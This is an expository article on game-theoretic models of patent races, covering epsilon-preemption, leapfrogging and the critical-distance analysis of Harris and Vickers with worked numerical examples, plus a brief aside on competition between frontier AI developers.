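# Leads, leapfrogging and epsilon-preemption in multistage patent races

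## What makes competition in research a race

In a patent race, firms compete to make a particular discovery first by investing in research. The winner receives a prize, often a patent, a legal right to exclude others from using the invention for some years. The losers receive nothing, although *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) allows for a smaller prize, such as the profit from imitating the winner. Economists study these races partly because the result can determine who sells in a market. For example, a newcomer may be able to enter only by winning a patent that the established firm also wants. The same reasoning applies to scientists competing to publish a result first, and to any other contest that rewards whoever finishes first.

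Vickers (1985) used a running race to introduce the central problem in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. Running is painful, and the pain increases with speed, so runners compete only if they have a reasonable chance of winning the prize. A runner who starts some distance behind may decide that effort is futile and not run at all, in which case the leader can jog to the finish. A runner might also give up against a rival who is much faster or who wants the prize much more.

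Vickers offered this as a conjecture to prove or refute. The follower stays behind because the leader would outrun any challenge, so the leader never has to sprint. The difficulty is that this depends on whether the leader really would sprint if challenged, given how much sprinting hurts.

### Credible and empty threats

Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives a two-move example of a threat that is not worth believing. A newcomer considers entering a monopolist's market at a cost of 10. If the newcomer enters, the monopolist can share the market, which leaves the newcomer with 40 and the monopolist with 50, or start a price war, which leaves the newcomer with −10 and the monopolist with 0. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the monopolist keeps 300.

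Suppose the monopolist announces that it will answer entry with a price war. If the newcomer believes this, it stays out, and neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy alone. That makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. But the threat isn't credible, because once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist would earn 0 from a price war and 50 from sharing the market. The newcomer can work out beforehand that the monopolist would share, so it enters.

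Backward induction starts at the last move and works back to the first. Here it yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to one another after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Reinhard Selten proposed this requirement in 1965. It allows threats only if the player who makes them would want to carry them out when the time came. A monopolist that could commit in advance to a price war would have a credible threat and would never need to carry it out.

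*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004) applies the method to a small race. Two players take turns, each time standing still at no cost, taking one step at a cost of 1, or taking two steps at a cost of 4. The high cost of the double step corresponds to Vickers's pain. The first player to reach the finish line wins a prize worth between 6 and 7. If both players stand still in succession, the game ends and nobody wins.

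Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is three. If the follower moves, the leader's best reply is to take both remaining steps at once, which costs 4 and wins a prize worth more than 6. A single step would let the follower finish on its next turn. The follower would therefore pay for its move and still lose, so it doesn't move. Because the leader's threat to take both steps at once is credible, it can take them one at a time instead, at a total cost of 2.

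But a one-step lead does not always determine the winner. If the leader is three steps from the finish line, the follower is four steps away, and the follower moves first, the follower takes two steps and passes the leader. It is then two steps from the line with its rival at three, and it goes on to win at a total cost of 6, just less than the prize is worth. If the original leader had moved first, it would have won. In all these positions only one player runs, and the presence of a rival makes that player hurry only on the first turn, and only when the two start at similar distances.

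### Research without memory

Unlike Osborne's players, researchers do not know exactly how far each step will take them. Economists usually describe this uncertainty with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm makes a discovery, given that it has not yet made it. In the first influential models of research rivalry, each firm's hazard rate rose with its effort. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, each firm chooses its effort once and pays the whole cost at the outset. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms pay continuously until one succeeds.

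Vickers sets out both versions in a common notation. Let x₁ and x₂ be the hazard rates that two firms choose, V the value of the prize, r the discount rate and c(x₁) the cost of firm 1's effort. Firm 1's expected profit is then

- x₁V / (r + x₁ + x₂) − c(x₁) if it pays at the outset;
- (x₁V − c(x₁)) / (r + x₁ + x₂), less any fixed cost of starting, if it pays as it goes.

When more firms compete, each firm chooses less effort in Loury's formula and more in Lee and Wilde's. The comparison is loose because effort is a single payment in Loury's model and a running expense in Lee and Wilde's. Neither formula accounts for the research a firm has already done.

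That absence comes from the exponential distribution, which all these authors used for the time of discovery. Let e^(−z) be the probability that z units of knowledge are too few to make the discovery. For a firm that already has u units and has not succeeded, the probability that z more units will still be too few is

e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z),

whatever the size of u. Mathematicians call this property memorylessness. Throws of a die share it: a long run without a six leaves the chance of a six on the next throw at one in six.

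Suppose two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, and firm 1 began five years ago while firm 2 begins today. If firm 1 has not yet succeeded, each firm now has an even chance of winning, and the expected wait until one succeeds is 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or five years. Both figures would be the same if firm 1 had also started today. Its five years of work gave it a chance to finish early but do not improve its chances now. Firm 1 could raise its chance of winning to two in three by doubling its hazard rate from now on, but the advantage would last only as long as the extra effort.

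A race here means a contest for a prize in which past progress changes the present chance of winning. A lead is the difference in accumulated progress between two players, which economists measure in steps or in time. Nobody can be ahead in a contest where past progress has no such effect, so Vickers judged models of these contests to be "not really models of races at all", while allowing that they had been built for other purposes.

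Past progress can enter the calculation in several ways. One is to let knowledge itself raise the hazard rate. In Doraszelski's model a firm's hazard rate is

h = λu + γz^ψ,

where u now stands for current effort, z for accumulated knowledge, λ and γ for how much each contributes, and ψ for how quickly the value of extra knowledge grows or tails off. Setting γ to zero brings back the memoryless case. With λ = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and ψ = 1, a firm that makes one unit of effort and has five units of knowledge has a hazard rate of 0.2, while a beginner making the same effort has 0.1. Doraszelski also lets knowledge decay, as it does when experienced staff leave, so a firm that stops working can lose its lead.

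Another way is to divide the research into stages that a firm must complete in order. The chance of finishing a stage can still be memoryless, so a firm that has spent six months on it without success is no closer to finishing than when it began. But a firm keeps its progress from completed stages, so a firm with two stages left is ahead of a firm with three.

Vickers also notes that firms' luck may be related, whereas the early models treat it as independent. If the discovery requires a fixed but unknown amount of knowledge, the same for every firm, then the leader has already passed the follower's position without making the discovery. The follower therefore cannot succeed until it catches up, which gives the leader a reason to protect its lead.

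### Plans and responses

A race also needs players who can respond to each other. In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, firms make one choice at the start. In models that treat a patent race as an auction, each firm likewise makes a single bid. These firms cannot speed up when a rival draws close or quit when one pulls away.

A richer model can let each firm choose a plan of research over time. Game theorists call the firm's strategy open-loop if it fixes its plan at the outset and follows it whatever happens, and closed-loop, or responsive, if its effort at each moment depends on how much knowledge it and its rivals have by then. The runner who sees the leader far ahead and gives up is using a responsive strategy.

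Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, allowed firms to use responsive strategies, but in equilibrium each firm's effort depended only on the date. The model kept the exponential distribution, which left firms with nothing to respond to, so open-loop and responsive strategies led to the same result. Reinganum noted that this would not hold for other distributions. Vickers later showed that effort stops depending on the date too if firms discount the prize in the same way as their costs and face no final deadline. Each day without a discovery then leaves the firms in the same game as the day before, so they keep their effort constant, at the level in Lee and Wilde's simpler model.

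When past research counts toward winning, the choice between the two kinds of strategy can reverse the result. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), consider a race that is profitable for one firm but loses money for both if neither ever quits, which makes it a natural monopoly. If firms can commit themselves at the outset, the follower can announce that it will continue no matter what, and the leader's best reply is to drop out. This is an open-loop equilibrium, but it rests on the same kind of threat as the monopolist's price war, because a follower without a binding commitment would not want to continue at a loss against a leader that stayed in. For this reason Fudenberg and colleagues restrict their analysis to subgame-perfect equilibria, as does most later work on races.

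The distinction matters most where competitors are few. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) examine when a player's best reaction to one rival's change in strategy is negligible because every player is small. There is little reason to expect negligible reactions with two or three large competitors.

### When does a small lead end the competition?

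Once a model includes memory and response, it gives a definite answer to the question behind Vickers's conjecture, which is when a small lead ends the competition and when the race stays close. In the early memoryless models, firms compete until one of them makes the discovery. In some early models without luck, the slightest advantage makes the follower quit at once. Fudenberg and colleagues named this outcome epsilon-preemption, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. They regarded both outcomes as extreme cases and looked for the conditions that produce an intermediate one, in which firms compete hard while they are nearly level and the follower quits once the gap is large enough.

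Doraszelski doubted that followers give way as readily as most of the theory predicts, and cited the sequencing of the human genome. The company Celera Genomics entered in 1998 even though the publicly funded Human Genome Project had a long head start. The project increased its pace instead of easing off, and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but in Doraszelski's account Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000. A single case cannot refute a theory whose results depend on its assumptions.

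People now ask the same question about frontier AI, the most capable systems developers can build at a given time. If a small lead makes rivals give up, the leading developer can slow down and spend time on safety without being overtaken. If followers stay close, a developer that slows down may lose its place, so every developer has a reason to hurry. Developers can also use their existing systems to help build the next ones. Where that help is substantial, past progress raises the present chance of success, so the memoryless models no longer fit.

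## Epsilon-preemption: how a tiny head start can end a race

Economists first found epsilon-preemption in models without luck, where the firm that spends most is certain to win. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that it can also occur when discovery is random. In the first of their three models, a firm that starts slightly late would have almost the same chance of winning as its rival if it competed, but it stays out.

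### The model

Two firms can compete for a patent worth V. At each moment, a firm either does research at a fixed speed, which costs c per unit of time, or does none. A firm's experience, written ω, is the total time it has spent on research. Its hazard rate μ(ω) depends only on its experience and rises with it, so research done today helps the firm only by improving its chances later. A firm that stops cannot rejoin the race. The firms are equally good at research, and each sees how much experience the other has.

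A firm with experience ω earns μ(ω)V − c per unit of time on average. This is negative until the firm has enough experience, so research loses money at first and earns it back later.

The result requires the race to be a natural monopoly, a condition that two inequalities make exact. Let M(t) be the hazard rate added up over a firm's first t units of research, so that e^(−M(t)) is the probability that the firm has found nothing by then. Let r be the discount rate. A firm alone in the race expects a profit if

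∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − M(t)) (μ(t)V − c) dt > 0.

Two firms that start together and never quit each expect a loss if

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt − 2M(t)) (μ(t)V − c) dt < 0.

The only difference on the left-hand side is the 2. A rival makes the race more likely to end before a firm reaches its profitable period, which reduces the late gains more than the early costs.

Fudenberg and colleagues' Proposition 1 assumes that the race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end, and that firm 1 starts before firm 2. The race then has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which firm 1 does research until it makes the discovery and firm 2 drops out at once, however small the head start.

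### A worked example

Suppose the patent is worth 10 and research costs 4 a year. A firm cannot make the discovery in its first year of work, and after that its hazard rate is 1 a year. There is no discounting.

A firm alone in the race pays 4 for the first year. It then expects to wait one more year, at a cost of another 4, before it wins 10. Its expected profit is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2.

If two firms start together and both stay in the race, each pays 4 for the first year. Their combined hazard rate is then 2 a year, so they expect to wait another half a year, which costs each of them 2. Each has an even chance of winning the prize of 10, so each firm's expected payoff is 5 − 4 − 2 = −1.

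Now suppose one firm has a head start of 0.01 year, which is less than four days. If both firms stay to the end, the leader has 0.01 year in which it can make the discovery and the follower cannot. The leader has about a 1% chance of succeeding in that period. If it does not, the two firms have equal chances from then on. The follower therefore has a 49.5% chance of winning, and the leader has a 50.5% chance.

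Let a be the time left until the leader completes its first year. If both firms stay, their expected profits from that moment are

- 6(1 − e^(−0.01)) + 3e^(−0.01) − 4a for the leader, or about 3.030 − 4a;
- −4(1 − e^(−0.01)) + 3e^(−0.01) − 4a for the follower, or about 2.930 − 4a.

The first term in each line covers the period when only the leader can succeed. The leader then earns 10 − 4 = 6 a year on average, while the follower pays 4 a year and cannot win. The second term is the 3 that each firm expects once both can succeed, multiplied by the probability that the race gets that far. The last term is the cost of the work before either firm can succeed.

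The leader breaks even when a is 0.757, about 0.243 years after it started, on day 89. The follower breaks even when a is 0.733, about 0.267 years after the leader started, on day 98. For the nine days in between, the leader expects to profit from staying to the end even if the follower also stays, while the follower expects a loss.

The rest follows by backward induction. From day 89, the leader will stay in the race whatever the follower does. The follower would then expect to lose about 0.10 by staying, so it quits.

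Before day 89, the leader knows that it will have the race to itself if it holds out until then. Holding out from the follower's entry to day 89 costs the leader 0.93 and leaves it with a race worth 2.97, so it stays. The follower would also pay 0.93 to reach day 89, with no chance of a discovery on the way, and would then quit, so it does better not to enter.

A smaller head start narrows the gap between the two break-even dates but does not close it:

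| Head start (years) | Leader breaks even (years after its start) | Follower breaks even (years after the leader's start) | Follower's chance of winning if both stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.179 | 0.417 | 45.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.243 | 0.267 | 49.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.252 | 49.95% |

For small head starts, the gap is about two and a half times the head start, so a firm that starts an hour early breaks even about two and a half hours before its rival, and the same reasoning keeps the rival out. If the firms start at the same moment, both break even after 0.25 years, and the argument no longer determines which of them quits. Firm 1 quits in one equilibrium and firm 2 in another.

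### Why a nearly equal chance is not enough

When the follower enters, neither firm can expect to recover its costs if both stay in the race. Each would expect to spend a further 5.98. The leader, with a 50.5% chance of winning, would expect to win 5.05, and the follower, with a 49.5% chance, would expect to win 4.95. One of them has to give way, and the small difference in their positions determines which. The follower gives up because the leader can count on reaching a point where the leader would rather fight to the end than quit, but the follower would still lose money by fighting.

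Fudenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish winning by luck from leapfrogging, which means passing the leader in accumulated progress. A follower in this model could win by luck but cannot leapfrog, because both firms gain experience at the same rate while both are working. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite, which their other two models provide. Doraszelski lists the 1983 paper among deterministic models, but only the last of its three models is deterministic.

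The proof covers any hazard rate that rises with experience. It begins with the level of experience at which a firm would break even if both firms stayed until the discovery. The gap in experience stays constant while both firms work, so the leader reaches its break-even level first. A firm loses money in every period before it breaks even, so it never gains by staying for a while and then quitting unless it expects its rival to quit first.

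Suppose that in some equilibrium the leader might quit, and consider the last date at which it might do so. If the leader is willing to quit then, the follower, which is in a worse position, would expect a loss from staying and is certain to quit. But then the leader would do better to wait a moment longer and have the race to itself, which contradicts the assumption that it might quit at that date. The leader therefore never quits, and the follower never does any research because it can only lose money against such a rival.

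The published proof assumes that the hazard rate rises without jumps. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a somewhat longer proof removes this assumption. The example above needs the longer proof because its hazard rate jumps from 0 to 1.

### Earlier versions without luck

Fudenberg and colleagues said their argument extended the reasoning in two earlier papers. One, a 1982 article by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, treated a patent race as an auction. An established monopolist and a challenger each bid the amount they would spend on research, and the higher bidder wins. The winner's advantage is a stronger incentive to win rather than a head start.

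Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the monopolist. If a challenger wins the patent and enters the market, the monopolist's profits are worth 40 and the challenger's 30. The challenger will bid up to 30. The monopolist will bid up to 60, which is what it would lose by sharing the market, so it wins by bidding 30. The monopolist can outbid the challenger whenever the two firms' combined profits under competition would be smaller than the monopoly profit, even if the difference is tiny.

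Vickers pointed out a weakness in the auction: only the winner pays its bid, while real firms that lose cannot recover what they spent on research. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz had allowed for this in their 1980 paper, in a version without luck where the firm that spends most makes the discovery first and every firm loses what it has spent.

If the firms choose their spending simultaneously, there is no equilibrium in which every firm spends a fixed amount. A firm that is going to lose would rather spend nothing, and if its rivals spend nothing, the winner wants to spend as little as possible. With two firms, in equilibrium each firm picks an amount at random between zero and the value of the prize, with every amount equally likely.

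Dasgupta and Stiglitz avoided this by letting an active firm move first. That firm spends the full value of the prize, and the others spend nothing. This preempts every rival but leaves the firm no profit. In the head-start model, by contrast, the leader spends no more than it would without a rival, and in the example it keeps its expected profit of 2.

The results of these bidding models depend heavily on who moves first. In the example with the monopolist and the challenger, the monopolist must spend 30 to keep the challenger out if it moves first, even if losing bidders also pay. If the challenger moves first, it knows the monopolist would outbid it, so it spends nothing and the monopolist wins with the smallest possible bid. Vickers thought it unfortunate that moving second could be an advantage in a model of a race, and concluded that such models need a sequence of moves instead of a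 single bid.

Gilbert and Newbery argued that even a monopolist that is inefficient at research can outspend more efficient rivals. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that this holds only if firms cannot sell their patents afterwards, and that if they can, newcomers that are better at developing the technology always win.

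Vickers also considered the case of several patents, any one of which would let the challenger into the market. In the example, the monopolist would have to spend 30 on each patent to protect a gain of 60. Keeping the challenger out therefore only breaks even with two patents and loses money with three.

### What the result depends on

The natural-monopoly condition can fail if the prize is too large. In the worked example, a lone firm makes a profit if the prize is worth more than 8, and two firms that start together both make a profit if it is worth more than 12. Epsilon-preemption therefore requires a prize between 8 and 12.

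If the prize is worth 13, a firm that starts 0.01 years late expects a profit of about 0.46 even if the leader never quits, so it competes. If it starts more than about 0.125 years late (roughly six and a half weeks), it expects a loss and stays out, so only a lead longer than that can end this race.

The condition can also fail when firms can do research very slowly for very little money. In Doraszelski's model, cost rises faster than effort. If cost rises with the square of effort, a tenth of the effort costs a hundredth as much. Doing at least a little research is therefore always profitable, so the follower never drops out.

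Doraszelski computed the equilibria numerically and found that a firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, because its existing knowledge continues to improve its chances. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less hard early in the race if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the one before. The follower's extra effort does not contradict Proposition 1, because firms in the 1983 model must pay the full cost of research or leave.

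In *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023), the follower can also change the order of the race by gambling. As in the 1983 model, two equally able firms see each other's positions, pay to stay in the race, and cannot return once they leave. But the follower is worse off here, because only the firm currently ahead can make the discovery. If both firms could only progress at the same steady rate, the gap would never change and the follower would leave at once.

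Liu also gives each firm a risky method, which may move it forward quickly or set it back. The follower then stays in the race until the gap reaches a maximum size. It uses the risky method throughout, even if that method is slower on average than the safe one, because only a lucky jump can put it in front. The maximum gap grows with the ratio of the prize to the running cost. It shrinks to zero as the randomness of the risky method does, and epsilon-preemption returns.

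The leader may gamble too. Suppose the risky method is faster on average than the safe one, but not by enough for a firm without a rival to choose it. The leader then uses it when the follower is close to quitting, to drive the follower out.

Epsilon-preemption also requires firms to know who is ahead. If each firm in the worked example knew its rival's starting date only to within a week, and the head start were less than four days, neither would know which of them should quit. In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, the leader learns what the follower has done only after a lag, so a follower that is only slightly behind may use that time to catch up. Epsilon-preemption returns as the lag shrinks to zero. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies games in which competitors have private information that changes randomly over time, as it does when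 they improve their innovations.

The rule that a firm cannot return after it stops matters less than it may seem, since a firm that pauses only falls further behind. Fudenberg and colleagues did not need the rule in a version with separate periods and a fixed final date. They included it because their main version has no final date, and firms could then sustain other outcomes through threats and promises about later behavior, such as each holding back as long as the other does. If firms can pause and resume, a leader with a tiny head start cannot pause for long. A leader four days ahead would become the follower if it paused for five days while its rival kept working.

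The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the firms are equally efficient. Suppose the follower in the worked example pays 3.9 a year for research, 2.5% less than the leader's 4. The follower now breaks even about 0.236 years after the leader started, before the leader does at 0.243, so the leader has to quit despite its head start of 0.01 year.

Fudenberg and colleagues add that firms with different abilities are unlikely to know each other's costs and profits exactly. Rivals might then compete for a while, even if neither could leapfrog the other, until the less efficient or less motivated firm drops out.

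### Three or more firms

Fudenberg and colleagues prove Proposition 1 for two firms. Vickers describes Dasgupta's extension of the bidding models to one established firm and any number of challengers. The established firm moves first and spends as much as the patent is worth to a single challenger, and all the challengers stay out.

The head-start argument appears to extend to more than two firms, although this is an inference from the two-firm proof. Suppose again that the prize in the worked example is worth 13. Two firms that start together and stay each expect a profit of 0.5, while three each expect a loss of 1. If three firms start a few days apart, the third is the last to reach the point where it would stay to the end. It should therefore stay out, even though it is only days behind the second firm, while the first two compete despite the gap between them.

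However, results for two players do not always hold for larger groups. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler analysed a different kind of contest, in which firms choose when to make an investment that becomes cheaper over time. Once a firm invests, it earns a flow of profit that falls as more firms invest. If the later investors compete intensely enough to invest before one another, the earlier investors lose their incentive to preempt, and two or more firms invest at the same moment.

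## How far ahead is far enough

Firms in the head-start model can only work at a fixed speed or quit, so a follower cannot close the gap. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let each player choose how far to advance on each turn. A follower can then overtake if it is willing to spend enough, and the problem is to find how large a lead makes it unwilling to do so. Vickers's thesis presents this joint work in full.

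### The race and its critical distances

Two players, A and B, start at known distances from a finishing line and take turns. On each turn a player spends as much as it likes, including nothing, and the more it spends the farther it moves. Neither player gets back what it spends. The first player to reach the line takes the prize, which may be worth more to one player than to the other. There is no randomness, and both players see every move.

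Backward induction starts at the finishing line. Let C₁ be the greatest distance that A can cover in a single move without spending more than the prize is worth to it, and let D₁ be the corresponding distance for B. If A is within C₁ of the finishing line and B is within D₁, whoever moves next finishes at once, because otherwise the rival would finish on its next move.

Now suppose A is within C₁ but B is farther away than D₁. B cannot afford to finish in one move. If it makes a smaller move, A will finish before B's next turn. B therefore spends nothing, and A can take as many turns as it likes.

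That position is worth having, so the players will compete to reach it before the line itself is within range. Let C₂ be the greatest distance from which A can get within C₁ in one move, cover the rest at its own pace and still not lose money overall. C₃ is the greatest distance from which A can get within C₂ on the same terms, and so on. If the players do not discount the future,

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + w(Ω(Cₙ₋₁)),

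where w(a) is the distance A covers by spending a in one turn, and Ω(X) is the profit A would make from a distance X if it had no rival. A player at exactly Cₙ is therefore willing to spend all of its future profit on one move that puts it out of reach.

These critical distances, with the matching series D₁, D₂ and so on for B, divide all possible positions into four zones:

- A wins at its own pace, and B never moves, if A is within Cₙ and B is beyond Dₙ for some n.
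- B wins at its own pace, and A never moves, if B is within Dₙ and A is beyond Cₙ for some n.
- Whoever moves first wins if A is between Cₙ and Cₙ₊₁ while B is between Dₙ and Dₙ₊₁. The winner's first move takes it out of the rival's reach, and after that it sets its own pace.
- Nobody runs if both players are beyond all their critical distances, because even a player without a rival would lose money.

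In Vickers's terms, a player is in its safety zone when it wins no matter who moves first, and the race is in a trigger zone when the outcome depends on who moves first. A lead is large enough when it puts the leader in its safety zone. Vickers says the result extends directly to any number of players.

### Osborne's race, from the line back to six steps

Osborne's small race, in which one step costs 1, two steps cost 4 and the prize is worth between 6 and 7, is a simplified version of this model that Vijay Krishna suggested. The critical distances follow from the formula:

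| Last critical distance | Cost of finishing from there at one step a turn | Prize minus that cost | Steps a player can buy at once for that sum | Next critical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 to 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 6 |

The steps therefore fall into four bands: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 alone, and 6 alone. The player in the nearer band wins, and if both are in the same band, the first to move wins. The next table gives the winner from every starting position, where "first" means whoever moves first.

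| | A at 1 | A at 2 | A at 3 | A at 4 | A at 5 | A at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B at 1** | first | first | B | B | B | B |
| **B at 2** | first | first | B | B | B | B |
| **B at 3** | A | A | first | first | B | B |
| **B at 4** | A | A | first | first | B | B |
| **B at 5** | A | A | A | A | first | B |
| **B at 6** | A | A | A | A | A | first |

A player seven or more steps away would have to spend at least 7, so it never starts. If both players are that far away, neither starts.

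A two-step lead always decides this race. A one-step lead decides it when the players are 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6 steps from the finish, but not when they are 1 and 2 or 3 and 4 steps away. Suppose A is 5 steps away, B is 6 steps away, and B moves first. B would be safe only if it got to 4 steps away. The double step would cost 4 and finishing would cost another 4, for a total of 8. If B took a single step to draw level, A would then move to 4 and be safe. B therefore stays where it is.

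The bands are narrower farther from the finish because a player with a long way to go has less profit to spend on a burst of speed. A small lead is therefore more likely to decide Osborne's race early than near the finish.

### Why the winner moves as if it were alone

The grid also shows that a rival rarely makes the winner hurry. If A moves first, only four of the 36 starting positions within six steps lead either player to take a double step: A at 2 with B at 1 or 2, and A at 4 with B at 3 or 4.

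Elsewhere the winner can take single steps because its threat to sprint is credible, as in the earlier example where the players are two and three steps from the finish. This confirms Vickers's conjecture about the leader who jogs to the finish.

The threat can be credible even when carrying it out would lose money on the race as a whole. Suppose both players are four steps from the finish and A moves first. A pays 4 for a double step and expects B to give up. If B also takes a double step, both are two steps from the finish and it is A's turn. A can win only by paying another 4, for a total of 8, and the prize is worth less than 7. Osborne points out that A should still pay. A has already spent the first 4, so it loses 4 if it stops and less than 2 if it finishes.

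Harris and Vickers conclude that the mere possibility of a challenge may make little or no difference to an established firm's behavior. If the model applies to patent races, this is awkward for competition policy, because potential rivals may not push the firm to work harder.

### The leader must be able to afford its threat

Suppose both players are three steps away and A moves first. A spends only 3 in equilibrium, but if B advanced after A's first step, A would need to take a double step, bringing its total spending to 5. Osborne (2023), in *Solution manual for An Introduction to Game Theory*, works out what happens if A can never spend more than 3 and B has no limit.

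If A takes its first step, it has 2 left and can no longer pay for a double step. B can then advance and win at a total cost of 5, for a profit of more than 1. A therefore does better not to move, because it has enough money to finish the race but not enough to defend its lead. B then wins with single steps at a total cost of 3.

The race is harder for A when both start four steps from the finish, because A must be able to spend 8 to deter B, more than the prize is worth. If lenders would advance A only the value of the prize and B could spend freely, B would win even though A moves first.

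Research budgets are just as important in related work. Leininger (1988), in *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, models a patent race as a dollar auction, in which bidders take turns raising their bids and the loser also pays. The firms' budgets help determine who wins and how much the winner has to spend. A newcomer with better access to loans can therefore win the patent and make a profit, even if the established firm values it more.

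Some evidence suggests that money matters in practice. Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, studied US pharmaceutical patents awarded between 1975 and 1999. The results support their prediction that a firm is more likely to win if it has more cash and assets before the race, and less likely if its rivals have more. This fits Osborne's account but does not isolate the effect of the threat, because rich firms may also win simply by paying for more research.

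### Distance, value, patience and efficiency

Whether a player is ahead depends on more than distance. Osborne's manual also solves the race when B values the prize at between 4 and 5 and A still values it at between 6 and 7. B's critical distances fall from 2, 4, 5 and 6 to 2, 3 and 4. When both players are four steps away, A now wins regardless of who moves first. When A is five steps away and B is four, A wins if it moves first, even though it starts behind.

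Harris and Vickers name four factors that decide the winner: distance, how much each player values the prize, how heavily each discounts the future, and how efficiently each turns money into progress. To show how these combine, Vickers lets the time between turns shrink toward zero. If speed becomes steadily more expensive, a player can cover little ground in a short turn, even by spending the whole value of the prize. The trigger zones then shrink to a single curve that separates the two safety zones, and it almost never matters who moves first.

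The algebra is simplest when a player that spends at a rate a moves at a speed of √a, so that doubling its speed costs four times as much. Let r be the player's discount rate and V the value of the prize. With no rival, its expected profit from a distance X is

Ω(X) = (√V − X√r)²,

so it will run from any distance up to √(V/r). In a turn of length t, a player that spends all this profit moves √(tΩ). The ratio of these moves gives the slope of the boundary between the safety zones. If A is at a distance X and B at a distance Y, the boundary satisfies

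dY/dX = (√V_B − Y√r_B) / (√V_A − X√r_A),

starting from X = Y = 0.

If the discount rates are equal, the boundary is the straight line Y = X√(V_B/V_A), where X and Y are A's and B's distances from the finish. Suppose both rates are 10% a year, and the prize is worth 40 to A and 10 to B. Then A is willing to race from up to 20 units away and B from up to 10, and the boundary is Y = X/2. If A is 12 units from the finish, B wins only if it is within 6. At 8 units, B gives up even though it is well ahead, and A wins unopposed.

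Patience works differently. If the discount rates are unequal, the boundary is a curve:

1 − Y√(r_B/V_B) = (1 − X√(r_A/V_A))^√(r_B/r_A).

Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each player, but A discounts the future at 2.5% a year and B at 10%. When A is 2 units from the finish line, B must be within 1.9 to win, so the two are nearly equal. When A is 10 units away, B must be within 7.5, and when A is 16 units away, B must be within 9.6. The advantage of being more patient therefore grows with distance from the finish. A straight line satisfies the equation only when the discount rates are equal, although Vickers's thesis gives one for unequal rates too.

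Efficiency is the easiest factor to include. A player that gets twice as far for the same money is in the same position as an ordinary player with half as far to go.

If the players differ only in distance, the boundary is the line Y = X, and the slightest lead decides the race. Fudenberg and colleagues found the same epsilon-preemption in a race with random discovery. When turns are longer, a follower that moves first can sometimes close a small gap before the leader can respond. The lead a player needs therefore depends on how far its rival can afford to move in one turn.

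### When one player only wants to stop the other

An established monopolist may have no use for a new patent except to keep it from a newcomer. Vickers calls this an asymmetrical race. The challenger gains if it wins the patent. The incumbent does equally well whether it wins or nobody does, but loses if the challenger wins.

This changes the incumbent's calculation. A player that wants the prize must keep enough money in hand to reach the finishing line. An incumbent that only wants to block its rival can spend up to the whole of its threatened loss on one move, because it can stop as soon as it is safe. If V is that loss, and if neither player discounts the future, the incumbent's critical distances are simply

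Eₙ = n × w(V).

Suppose the incumbent in Osborne's race stands to lose between 6 and 7. It can always afford a double step, so its critical distances are 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on without end. The challenger's remain 2, 4, 5 and 6. The outcomes are then as follows:

| Challenger's distance | Incumbent blocks, whoever moves first | First mover gets its way | Challenger wins, whoever moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
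| 1 or 2 | never | incumbent at 1 or 2 | incumbent at 3 or more |
| 3 or 4 | incumbent at 1 or 2 | incumbent at 3 or 4 | incumbent at 5 or more |
| 5 | incumbent at 1 to 4 | incumbent at 5 or 6 | incumbent at 7 or more |
| 6 | incumbent at 1 to 6 | incumbent at 7 or 8 | incumbent at 9 or more |

Suppose a challenger is six steps from the line and an incumbent is eight steps away. In the ordinary race, the incumbent would be too far away to run. Here, if the incumbent moves first, it takes a double step to six, and the challenger gives up. If the challenger took one step to five, the incumbent would move to four and be safe again. If the challenger took two steps to four, it would be safe, but it would spend 8 in total. The race therefore stops after the incumbent has spent 4, and neither firm ever reaches the line.

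The advantage increases with distance. Vickers works out an example with very short turns and no discounting. With suitable numbers, a challenger without a rival would run from up to 10 units away, and an incumbent with the same stake and the same ability can block it from the following distances:

| Challenger's distance | Greatest distance from which the incumbent can block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 |
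| 5 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 13.7 |

These figures again assume that doubling the pace takes about four times the spending, apart from a small amount of effort that produces no progress. In an ordinary race between equals, the two columns would be identical.

In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, monopoly survives because the incumbent has more at stake than the challenger, but in the asymmetrical race it can survive without that difference. Vickers notes that a challenger can give up even if it is closer to the finish, is better at research and has more to gain from winning than the incumbent has from stopping it.

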